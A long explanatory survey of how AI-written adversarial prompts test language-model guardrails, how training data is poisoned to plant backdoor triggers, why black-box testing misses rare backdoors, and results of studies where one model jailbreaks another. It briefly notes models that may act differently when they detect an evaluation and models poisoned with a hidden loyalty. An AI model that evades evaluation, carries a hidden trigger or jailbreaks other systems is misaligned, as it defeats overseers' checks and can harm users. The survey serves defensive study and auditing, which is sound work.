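# AI-generated adversarial prompts as tests of guardrails, data poisoning and instruction tuning

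## Basic concepts of guardrails, instruction tuning and data poisoning

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies build chatbots and software agents on such models and add guardrails, which are safeguards against harmful output that developers either train into the model or place around it as filters. Nobody can yet confirm by inspection that a guardrail works, so developers and outside researchers try to break it, often using another language model to write the test prompts. They also use automated prompts to check whether someone tampered with a model's training data, and whether training the model to follow instructions left weaknesses.

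The *target model* is the model under test. An *attacker model* is a language model that writes *adversarial prompts*, inputs meant to make the target break its rules or reveal a weakness. A *judge model* decides whether a response counts as a failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts, or of test items, that end in a failure, and it can be unreliable. *Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its failures. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines a *jailbreak* as a prompt intended to get around restrictions on a model's output. When counting jailbreaks, it is more useful to include only prompts or conversations that actually get past the guardrails.

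Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances runs a support chatbot with one rule, which is to reply in English, because the staff who check the transcripts read no other language. A customer sends an English message containing a certain phrase, and the chatbot answers in German. The reply harms nobody, but the company wants to know why it happened, and the cause may lie at almost any stage of the model's development.

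### The making of a chat model

Published accounts agree closely on the order of the stages. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model, describes pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning, in that order. Each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, also describes this. A flaw introduced early is therefore still present when the next stage begins, and later training may remove it, hide it or leave it unchanged.

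Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge. Instella-MoE's pretraining used 7.1 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), so that the model assigns a higher probability to each token x_t given the tokens before it. This loss does not distinguish trustworthy pages from doctored ones. Much of the text comes from the public web, so nearly anyone who can publish a page can try to get it into the training data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) singles out pretraining because an attack on any later stage requires some access to the developer's pipeline. Vassilev and colleagues add that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, whose content can change before a developer downloads it. As a partial remedy, the dataset's publisher can supply a cryptographic fingerprint of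 the data, and the developer can check the download against it.

The guardrail here is data filtering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and the many languages of the web make it harder. It would probably do little to protect the appliance company, because a filter for harmful content is unlikely to remove a harmless paragraph of German, whatever phrase precedes it.

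Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, higher-quality selection of text, about 1.9 trillion tokens for K2-Horizon. Whoever supplies or selects that text could poison it, though an outsider presumably has less influence here than in pretraining. Most developers add no behavioural guardrail this early. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) proposes mixing in worked examples of safe and useful answers before the model learns to follow instructions.

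The next stage is *instruction tuning*, further training on example requests and answers, usually called supervised fine-tuning. It turns a text predictor into a model that answers questions, and developers commonly use it to give the model its first examples of refusals and house rules. The appliance company would add its own examples at this stage, a few thousand English questions paired with English answers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that outside contractors write much of this material and that an adversary might join them to tamper with it. They also concede that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less than that of poisoning through the web.

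Preference and safety training then shapes which of several possible answers the model gives. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. The instruction-tuned model writes several responses to a prompt, people rank them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict the ranking. The developer then trains the chat model to maximise the average of r(x, y) minus a penalty β·KL(π‖π_ref). Here r is the predicted reward for answer y to prompt x, and the penalty grows as the model in training, π, drifts away from a reference model π_ref. The guardrail is the raters' preference against harmful answers, or in this case German ones. Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they collect known jailbreaks and train the model to handle them properly.

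Anyone who supplies rankings can supply bad ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises work on a variant of this training that has no separate reward model. In that work, corrupting as little as 0.5 per cent of the preference data produced harmful behaviour.

The last guardrails are outside the model's weights. The company writes instructions that the chatbot receives before every conversation, and it can screen both what customers send and what the chatbot replies. Bengio and colleagues rate such content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but they note that some attacks get through, and they favour combining several independent safeguards, which is called defence-in-depth. A language detector on the output would have stopped the German reply whatever its cause, but it would not have removed the cause.

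Bad data can still arrive at this point in two ways. A company that builds on another firm's model inherits whatever that firm, or someone upstream of it, put into the weights. Developers also often continue fine-tuning after release, partly in response to user feedback, so customer messages may become training examples.

### Three explanations for one German reply

The most mundane explanation is that instruction tuning never taught the model to apply the English rule to this sort of message. Suppose the phrase was the German name of a kettle, and the tuning examples contained no foreign product names. The model could have learned only to "answer short English questions in English", so a German name was enough to make it break the English rule without anyone intending it.

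Real safety rules fail in this way, and one well-measured example is how unevenly safety training carries over between languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) took 200 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, produced variants in 60 languages and counted how often open models complied. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave an unsafe answer to none of the original English requests but to 13.7 per cent of the translated variants. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct went the other way, from 13.0 per cent in English to 5.3 per cent in translation, so a result in one language is a poor guide to results in another. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that, inside models, prompts in the languages it studied connect only weakly to the patterns associated with safety in English. This evidence is correlational, so it suggests a mechanism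 but doesn't prove it.

A second possibility is that the rule was sound and the customer got around it. The chatbot answers ordinary messages in English, even those that contain foreign product names, but this customer wanted German and used a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model break its rule. Jailbreaks are plentiful. Bengio and colleagues report that one crowd-sourcing effort gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

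Jailbreaks and failures to generalise can overlap. Vassilev and colleagues trace some jailbreaks to a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its safety rules, and others to inputs that the safety training never covered. Jailbreaks of the second kind are generalisation failures that someone deliberately looked for. Another user could trigger the same failure by accident, and transcripts of the two conversations may not show who did it on purpose.

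In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants examples in training data to change what the trained model does. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses, and the *trigger* is the word, phrase, topic or situation that activates it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) writes the planted examples as pairs (T(x), y_adv), where T adds the trigger to an ordinary input x and y_adv is the output the attacker wants. The model behaves as it should when given x without the trigger.

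Souly and colleagues tested a case almost identical to the appliance company's. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They measured the attack success rate, how often the model stayed in English without the trigger, and how often it stayed in English after a similar-looking phrase that was not the trigger. Immediately after the poisoning, the trigger worked nearly every time, and the other two scores did not drop. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor slowly and by uneven amounts.

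More conversation can help to tell the explanations apart. If the rule failed to generalise, other foreign product names should cause trouble too. If the customer found a jailbreak, the same wording will often work for requests unrelated to kettles. If there is a backdoor, the exact phrase switches the language but similar phrases do not. None of these signs is conclusive. A *clean control*, a comparable model trained without the suspect data, would come much closer to settling the matter because it should share the first two weaknesses but lack the backdoor. However, outsiders rarely have access to such a model.

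The distinction affects which repair will work. More varied examples can close a gap in generalisation, and adversarial training can make a known jailbreak less effective, but a backdoor may survive both. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that alignment training, the preference and safety stage, deactivated backdoors from the fine-tuning data without eliminating them. Part of the reason may be that preference training corrects only the answers that raters rank, and raters never see the German output if no training prompt contains the trigger.

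### What the tester has access to

How much a tester can learn depends on their access to the model. With *black-box access*, the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* also lets the tester read the model's weights and internal activity. Vassilev and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call the range of cases in between "gray-box". This difference matters in practice because many developers publish a model's weights but not its training data.

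Bengio and colleagues describe increasing levels of access to a model. At the lowest level, outsiders have no access. The next levels allow use through a particular application such as a chat window, then direct requests from the tester's own code, then fine-tuning of the hosted model. Above these, testers can download the weights, and at the highest level they also get the data and training code. Someone who tests the appliance chatbot through the company's website is testing the model, its standing instructions and its filters together, and cannot easily tell which of them produced a refusal. A tester with the weights can run the model without the instructions or filters. A tester with the training data could search it for the phrase, and one with checkpoints from every training stage, such as those released for Instella-MoE, could in principle find out at which stage the German first appeared.

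### One method for three faults

Most testers are near the bottom of that ladder, which largely explains why they try the same automated prompting on everything. From outside, all three faults look alike because in each case some input leads to an output that breaks a rule. A tester can therefore set up a loop in which the attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, the judge model scores the answer and the attacker model tries again. Vassilev and colleagues note that this loop requires only query access to each model and no person to refine the prompts. It also requires no theory of what went wrong. If the appliance company asks for English messages that get German replies, the loop may find a confusing product name, a jailbreak or the planted phrase, and it will count each as a success.

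The loop is more likely to find a gap in generalisation than a backdoor, however, because a search improves by building on near misses. The attacker model can refine a jailbreak that half works, such as one that produces a reply with a single German sentence, and several different prompts will usually expose the same gap. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted produced almost no near misses, since the model kept replying in English to a phrase that resembled the trigger. Attackers have good reason to want this. Vassilev and colleagues make rarity part of their definition of a *trojan*, a near-synonym for backdoor, because users would notice a trigger that came up often in normal operation. Ordinary evaluation can miss a backdoor for the same reason, so clean test results cannot rule one out.

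A judge model can only flag the kind of failure that someone described to it. A switch to German is easy to see, but if the planted behaviour had been slightly worse advice about warranties, the loop might have hit the trigger, produced the bad answer and continued without flagging it. Even a German reply does not prove that the tester has found the planted phrase, since some unrelated input may cause the same behaviour. *Trigger recovery* means finding the trigger itself, which is much harder to show than the behaviour.

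There are five kinds of public evidence on how well these tests work. The first is theory, which sets limits on what any amount of prompting can establish. The second is controlled experiments, in which researchers use one language model to attack another and count the failures. In the third, researchers plant a backdoor themselves and check whether a method finds it. The fourth is blind audits, in which researchers don't tell the auditor what they planted. The auditor may be a person or an *investigator agent*, a language model that questions the target over many turns to find hidden behaviour. The fifth is tests and records from deployed systems, which come closest to the situation of the appliance company, which can see a reply in German but doesn't know what caused it.

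## What testing with prompts can establish in principle

Suppose the appliance company tests its chatbot before customers use it again. It draws n prompts at random from a large pool in which a fraction p would produce a German reply. Each prompt has probability 1 − p of not exposing the fault, so the probability that none of them exposes it is (1 − p)^n, and the company sees at least one German reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one prompt in 100,000 exposes the fault, the company has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of finding it with 10,000 prompts. It needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

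The same formula shows which failure rates a run with no failures can rule out. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 10,000 prompts produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on p is about 0.03 per cent, so a million conversations could still produce about 300 German replies.

Clean results have some value as evidence, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A test of modest size can provide good evidence about common faults but very little about rare ones. To compare a worrying failure rate p₁ with an acceptable rate p₀, a tester multiplies the prior odds of the worrying rate by ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^n after n clean replies. If the two rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a clean run of 520 prompts, the size of one widely cited benchmark, cuts the odds of the worrying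 rate by a factor of almost 14. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a tester who began at even odds would still give the worrying rate a probability of about 44 per cent after the same run.

These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because they assume independent prompts. Test sets usually contain families of paraphrases, and a model that handles one paraphrase will probably handle the rest of its family. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. Replies to a single prompt vary too. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict from 20 runs only 92.5 per cent of the time.

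### Test prompts and real prompts

The bound of 3/n holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all the failures occur on a set of prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never samples. A test that finds no failures then puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. Someone who plants a backdoor deliberately creates a version of this case, since the trigger may be extremely rare in the company's test pool while the attacker can send it every time.

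Test prompts can differ a lot from real users' prompts even without an attacker. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within a benchmark scored about 0.18 for textual similarity to each other, but about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. Because the real queries were ordinary chat, the comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble actual attacks.

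If the test prompts do resemble real ones, developers can sometimes learn more about rare failures than they would by counting them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a bad answer, even when the model usually refused. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extended it to larger numbers of prompts. When they forecast the risk from 90,000 prompts using only 900, their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time.

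This works because many seemingly harmless prompts have a small chance of producing a failure, and the method extrapolates from those chances. A trigger that has no effect until it is complete would probably leave the ten highest values unchanged, and the forecast would then miss the backdoor.

### Searching instead of sampling

An attacker model doesn't have to draw prompts at random. It can find jailbreaks with far fewer prompts than the sampling formula implies, because it can build on prompts that almost work. It loses most of that advantage when a backdoor has no such near misses. For example, a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 125 trillion possible combinations. If the target model reacted slightly to each correct word, a tester could find the words one at a time in at most 150,000 guesses. If it reacts only to the whole phrase, the search would take about 2,000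 years on average at a thousand prompts a second.

Real triggers can be much easier to hit than this. If the trigger is a topic or a writing style, many inputs will activate it, and random sampling may be enough to find it. A tester who suspects particular phrases can also try them directly. But Jones and colleagues note that a search may explore the wrong kind of input or find failures too rare to matter in practice.

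A failed search also has to be analysed differently from a clean random sample. Kaur counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if one attacker model sends a hundred probes, because each prompt depends on the earlier replies. The strength of the evidence from that trial depends on how often such a campaign succeeds against faulty models (q₁) and against sound ones (q₀). For example, if q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is faulty by nine. A clean random benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence for distinguishing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate.

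If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the tester learns nothing from a failed campaign, even though the method usually succeeds. This is a problem for anyone looking for poisoning with a method that mostly finds jailbreaks, because the method may succeed equally often against poisoned and clean models. Measuring q₁ requires models with known faults, which is one good reason for researchers to plant backdoors themselves.

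### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

No search method, however good, would work against some backdoors. The central results are in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes a malicious company that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, for a client. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

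Their first theorem concerns black-box access. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, though nobody has proved it. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored version, and no efficient tester can distinguish the classifier it produces from a normally trained one by sending inputs. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem.

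The theorem guarantees that even a tester who can query both the honest classifier and the backdoored one cannot feasibly find an input on which they differ. A clean control is therefore no help to someone who has only prompts and has never seen the trigger in use. The appliance company is better placed because it has a transcript of the suspicious message and could replay it on a clean control. But the theorem also guarantees that examples of triggered inputs would not help the company produce new ones.

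The second theorem covers white-box access, in which the tester sees all the weights and the training data. For certain small networks with one layer of randomly chosen features, the tester can have this access and still be unable to tell whether there is a backdoor. The proof assumes that some problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, have no efficient solution. A similar result for another type of one-layer network depends on a different assumption about which problems are hard to solve.

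Neither theorem shows that any current language model contains such a backdoor. Both are about classifiers and assume that the attacker controls the training process, which is far more than the ability to put documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues thought existing statistical methods could probably detect backdoors planted by data poisoning. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box result also requires weights drawn from a known random distribution, whereas a pretrained model's weights have no such known distribution.

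Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the theorems in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They proved a white-box result for neural networks of any depth and adapted the idea to language models. Their construction requires an honest developer to first scramble the model with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of hiding how a program works that is still far too slow for practical use. The version for language models also assumes a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary text. They describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

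*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes backdoors that do not rely on obfuscation. The honest and backdoored weights have almost the same probability distribution, so a tester could hardly tell them apart even with unlimited computing power. The result requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, and limits on how much the later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Developers normally train the first layer of a language model, so the theorem does not cover language models. The backdoor is also unusual in that it makes very different inputs produce nearly identical outputs.

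### Limits on what poisoning can hide

One result on data poisoning is more encouraging. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of training examples, in effect the bad answers paired with triggered prompts. The attacker's rule for what counts as a trigger must then be learnable from examples, because the model learned it that way. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the attacker's training procedure and recover the rule to about the same accuracy.

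Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. When the secret rule was simple, the attackers' models applied it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defenders' models recovered it with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule was cryptographically hard, both sides' models did no better than chance.

To get labelled examples, a defender who has never seen the trigger still has to find inputs that activate it, and Kaneko says explicitly that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide those inputs. The appliance company has one suspicious message to start from, but it may need many more.

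### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might not need to find the trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Its introductory example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, so that u cancels out. Repeating this with fresh random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely, even if the program always gets x + y wrong.

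They proved that similar methods remove backdoors using only black-box access when the correct answers follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or polynomial. Customer support has no obvious equivalent, since nobody knows how to split a question about a broken kettle into random questions whose answers combine into the right reply. Removing backdoors from language models this way is therefore still mostly a hope.

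Another approach is to inspect each input as it arrives. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) modelled this as a game in which an attacker must plant a backdoor for a randomly chosen trigger and a defender must recognise that trigger when it appears. The defender can win efficiently if the model belongs to a class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples. They also proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence works in every case for the much larger class of all circuits of reasonable size. It is unclear whether actual language models belong to a class that can be defended efficiently.

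### Whether auditors need to see inside the model

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. In their view, prompts alone are not enough because there are so many possible inputs that auditors must guess which ones matter. They add that a developer who knows the test can fix the tested cases without fixing the underlying fault, and that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot distinguish the model's behavior from the effects of its filters.

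An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would make the model more likely to fail, manipulate its internal activity directly, or fine-tune it to see whether hidden abilities emerge. Casper and colleagues concede that this advantage is smaller for language models than for image models. Text comes in discrete pieces that an optimiser cannot adjust smoothly, and some black-box attacks on language models are competitive with white-box ones.

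Casper and colleagues' strongest claim is that a finite number of queries can guarantee nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions. This is true, but a statistical bound needs only the assumption that test and real prompts come from the same source. That assumption may be reasonable for accidental faults in ordinary use, but it isn't for deliberate backdoors. For backdoors, the black-box theorem of 2022 supports their position more firmly than their own examples do.

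Testers can miss a backdoor even with white-box access. The second theorem of 2022 shows that weights can hide a backdoor, at least in simple networks. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave search methods full access to poisoned language models, but the searches tended towards generic jailbreaks and never recovered the planted triggers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. That evidence is weaker the more the test differs from normal use, and Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it detects an evaluation. Still, one reproducible German reply establishes that the appliance chatbot has a fault, even if the auditor knows nothing about its weights. Black-box access is insufficient mainly for showing that a fault is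 absent.

The training data may be more useful than the weights for detecting poisoning. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour one politician. Auditors using fixed sets of prompts found nothing until they knew which politician to ask about, but a check of the training data identified poisoned examples.

Developers understandably object to sharing so much, since leaked weights or data could help competitors and criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run white-box tests through an interface that doesn't release the weights, or work at the developer's offices under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do on site. They acknowledge that it is still an open problem to design an interface flexible enough for a thorough audit and secure enough to prevent someone from reconstructing the model.

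## Experiments in which one language model attacks another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried the loop of attacker, target and judge models on a large scale, some months before the release of ChatGPT. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions, and the judge was a much smaller version they had trained to recognise offensive remarks.

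Without examples or feedback, the attacking model generated half a million different questions that someone might use to open a conversation. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7 per cent) led to offensive replies. Only 2.3 per cent of the questions tested were themselves offensive, so an ordinary user could plausibly have received offensive replies too.

Perez and colleagues then tried to make the attacker more efficient. When they showed it earlier questions, favouring those that had worked, the failure rate rose and the questions stayed about as varied. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for drawing offensive replies, pushed the rate above 40 per cent, but 78 per cent of the resulting questions contained the same word because the attacker kept repeating one successful pattern. A penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used in preference training, controls this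 trade-off between success and variety. With a slightly stronger penalty, the attacker's questions were about as hard and as varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

An attack success rate is difficult to interpret without a measure of variety. A rate of 40 per cent may come from one fault found thousands of times, while a rate of 3.7 per cent may cover dozens of different faults. A company repairing its chatbot needs varied questions, but hard questions better show what a determined attacker could do.

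The same half-million questions also led the chatbot to repeat at least 13 consecutive words from its training data in 1,709 replies. In another run, the attacker wrote 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 replies contained one. Some of these numbers belonged to real people or to helplines unrelated to the conversation. The failures could also help with repairs. Perez and colleagues traced one offensive joke to text that occurred 546 times in the training data.

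Automated and human testing found partly different faults. Of the 100 phrases that most often made a reply offensive, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset. Perez and colleagues recommended using both methods. They also warned that biases from training data limit both the attacker and the judge, which is a particular concern when both come from the same model.

### Tests for one application

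General test questions may miss the faults that matter to a particular product. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google Research method for generating tests for one application. Developers first decide what the tests should vary, such as forbidden topics, kinds of text and regions. A language model expands each of these into a list, and the developers remove irrelevant entries and decide how many prompts each part should get. The model then writes prompts that combine entries from the lists. Each prompt keeps the labels of its entries, so the developers can check which combinations they have covered.

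The appliance company might choose product lines, types of complaint and languages as its headings. Its list of products would probably include the kettle with the German name, so the test could easily reveal a failure to generalise. The test would contain an attacker's planted phrase only by luck.

Radharapu and colleagues demonstrated the method on an imaginary writing tool with users around the world. They generated 3,269 prompts and counted about 41 mentions of places per hundred prompts. Four existing datasets had fewer than three per hundred, and prompts from an adapted version of Perez and colleagues' method had none. In a hand-checked sample of 120 prompts, 92.5 per cent were good enough to use. Coverage was still uneven, with five places accounting for 53.4 per cent of mentions. These figures measure only coverage and quality, not whether the prompts would make the product fail.

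Later attackers mostly learn from feedback, sometimes over a long conversation. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, compared four such methods across more than 600 pairings of attacker and target, with up to 25 attempts at each harmful request. Attackers with higher scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. They therefore expect attackers of fixed ability, including people, to become less effective against newer models, and newer attackers to put existing models at greater risk. Four early Llama models resisted much better than expected from their scores, which suggests that heavy safety training can partly make up for lower ability.

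### Reasoning models as attackers

The best-known recent experiment had a much simpler setup. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026, *Nature Communications*) used ordinary reasoning models as attackers. These models work through a problem in writing before they reply. The attacker could plan its next message in this text, which the target did not receive.

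Four reasoning models attacked nine widely used target models. In each conversation, the attacker received one of 70 harmful goals, from seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons, and written guidance on how to conduct the conversation. It then talked to the target for ten turns without human help. The target had only a one-line instruction to be helpful and never received the goal directly. Each attacker pursued every goal against every target, which produced 25,200 replies. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5 and were told to give a 5 only to detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

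Hagendorff and colleagues report an overall success rate of 97.14 per cent, meaning that 68 of the 70 goals reached the top score with at least one pairing of attacker and target. This is not the share of conversations that succeeded, or the rate at which any one attacker defeated any one target. Attackers pursued each goal in 36 conversations, with 360 replies in total, and one top-scoring reply was enough for the goal to count as a success.

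A small success rate per reply can produce a very large success rate per goal when each goal receives many replies. If each reply had an independent 1 per cent chance of reaching the top score, about 97 per cent of goals would reach it at least once in 360 replies. The real replies were not independent, because successes clustered on the weaker targets, but top scores were uncommon. By category, they ranged from 2.31 per cent of replies for drugs to 7.89 per cent for cybercrime. These shares somewhat understate the danger, because two of the attackers usually stopped pressing once they had succeeded.

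The results for individual models, shown in the table below, are more informative. An attacker is counted as successful on a goal if it succeeded against at least one of the nine targets, and a target is counted as failing on a goal if at least one of the four attackers succeeded against it. The 95 per cent intervals come from the 2025 preprint by Hagendorff and colleagues.

| Role | Model | Goals reaching the top score, out of 70 | Rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
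|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90.00 | 81–95 |
| Attacker | Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14 | 77–93 |
| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| Attacker | Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86 | 7–23 |
| Target | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.00 | 81–95 |
| Target | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| Target | Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43 | 60–81 |
| Target | GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43 | 50–72 |
| Target | o4-mini | 24 | 34.29 | 24–46 |
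| Target | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86 | 23–45 |
| Target | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86 | 1–10 |

The other two targets were Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 3. The gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to be explained by the choice of the 70 goals, but the order of o4-mini and Llama 3.1 70B could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, and Grok 3 was a target and a judge. These overlapping roles could have affected the scores, although the judges' average scores agreed closely with the authors' own on a sample of 100 replies.

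Hagendorff and colleagues also put each harmful request directly to the targets. The average score across the targets was below 0.5, compared with averages of 1.7 to 2.2 for the three successful attackers. The conversations themselves must have made the targets more compliant, because the direct requests having far fewer chances to produce a top score does not explain a difference between averages. Claude 4 Sonnet had the third-highest average on direct requests, at 0.457, but was by far the most resistant target in conversation, so testing with direct requests alone would have given a misleading idea of which models were safest.

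As a second control, they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on a random subset of the goals. Only four of 900 replies reached the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential to the attacks, but one non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for this. Reasoning ability was clearly not enough by itself, since Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, averaged 0.55, compared with 0.885 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 often revealed its plan or confused the roles of attacker and target.

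The attackers' success also depended on their instructions. They apparently could not succeed when given only a brief order, and they mostly used approaches that the full instructions had suggested. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning models make jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts. That seems right for someone who already has good instructions, but the researchers developed theirs through extensive testing and did not publish them.

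They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of models becomes better at undermining the safeguards of earlier ones. The results of Panfilov and colleagues support this for models already in use, but also suggest that newer targets become harder to attack. The newest attackers could therefore become either more or less successful against the newest targets.

In a small trial of a defence, the researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received and repeated ten of the goals with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker. Only five of 900 replies reached the top score. The researchers did not measure whether the reminder made the targets less useful for harmless requests, and an attacker prepared for the reminder might do better.

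### Newer models and outside filters

None of the nine targets was a GPT-5 model, a Claude Opus model or any model released in 2026. The experiment added no separate filter to the targets and did not measure the effect of any filters that the providers might run. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) notes that providers of hosted models usually add layers of defence to the model's own safety training. The rates in the table therefore describe models from 2024 and 2025 with few added defences, and are a poor estimate of how often the same attackers would defeat a current product.

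Later experiments generally found lower rates. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models using a list of 7,826 harmful intents. The researchers counted a success only when at least four of five judge models from different companies confirmed it. The strongest family of attacks succeeded on 8.5 per cent of intents against Opus 4.8, 5.0 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.8 per cent against Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker model, so its higher rate is not evidence that it was weaker than Fable 5. These rates are also not comparable with Claude 4 Sonnet's 2.86 per cent, because the requests, attackers and standards of success all differed. Automated attacks still succeed against recent models often enough to matter when millions of people use those models.

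A *universal jailbreak* is a strategy that gets past the guardrails on most questions in a particular field, which makes it more serious than an attack that works only once. *AI Security Leaderboard* looked for universal jailbreaks in seven flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI and found none for some of them. It also reports that a target is generally harder to jailbreak when it reasons for longer before answering, so extra reasoning can help the target as well as the attacker.

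*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack other models, through repeated contests with them. The paper reports that its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones, which fits the general trend towards harder targets. The attacker still had some success against every model it trained against, and human testers may think of kinds of attack that it does not try.

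Average attack success rates can hide differences in where each model is weak. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) pitted Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against each other in 21 scenarios involving software agents. Attacks succeeded in 108 of 945 contests, or 11.43 per cent. In a larger follow-up with Opus as the attacker, one scenario required the target to protect a secret from its session. Opus failed in 38 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 14 and Gemini in 12. In another scenario, Gemini failed in 47 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A company choosing between these models would learn more from the scenario closest to its product than from the overall average.

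### Multiple-choice questions as a gap in training

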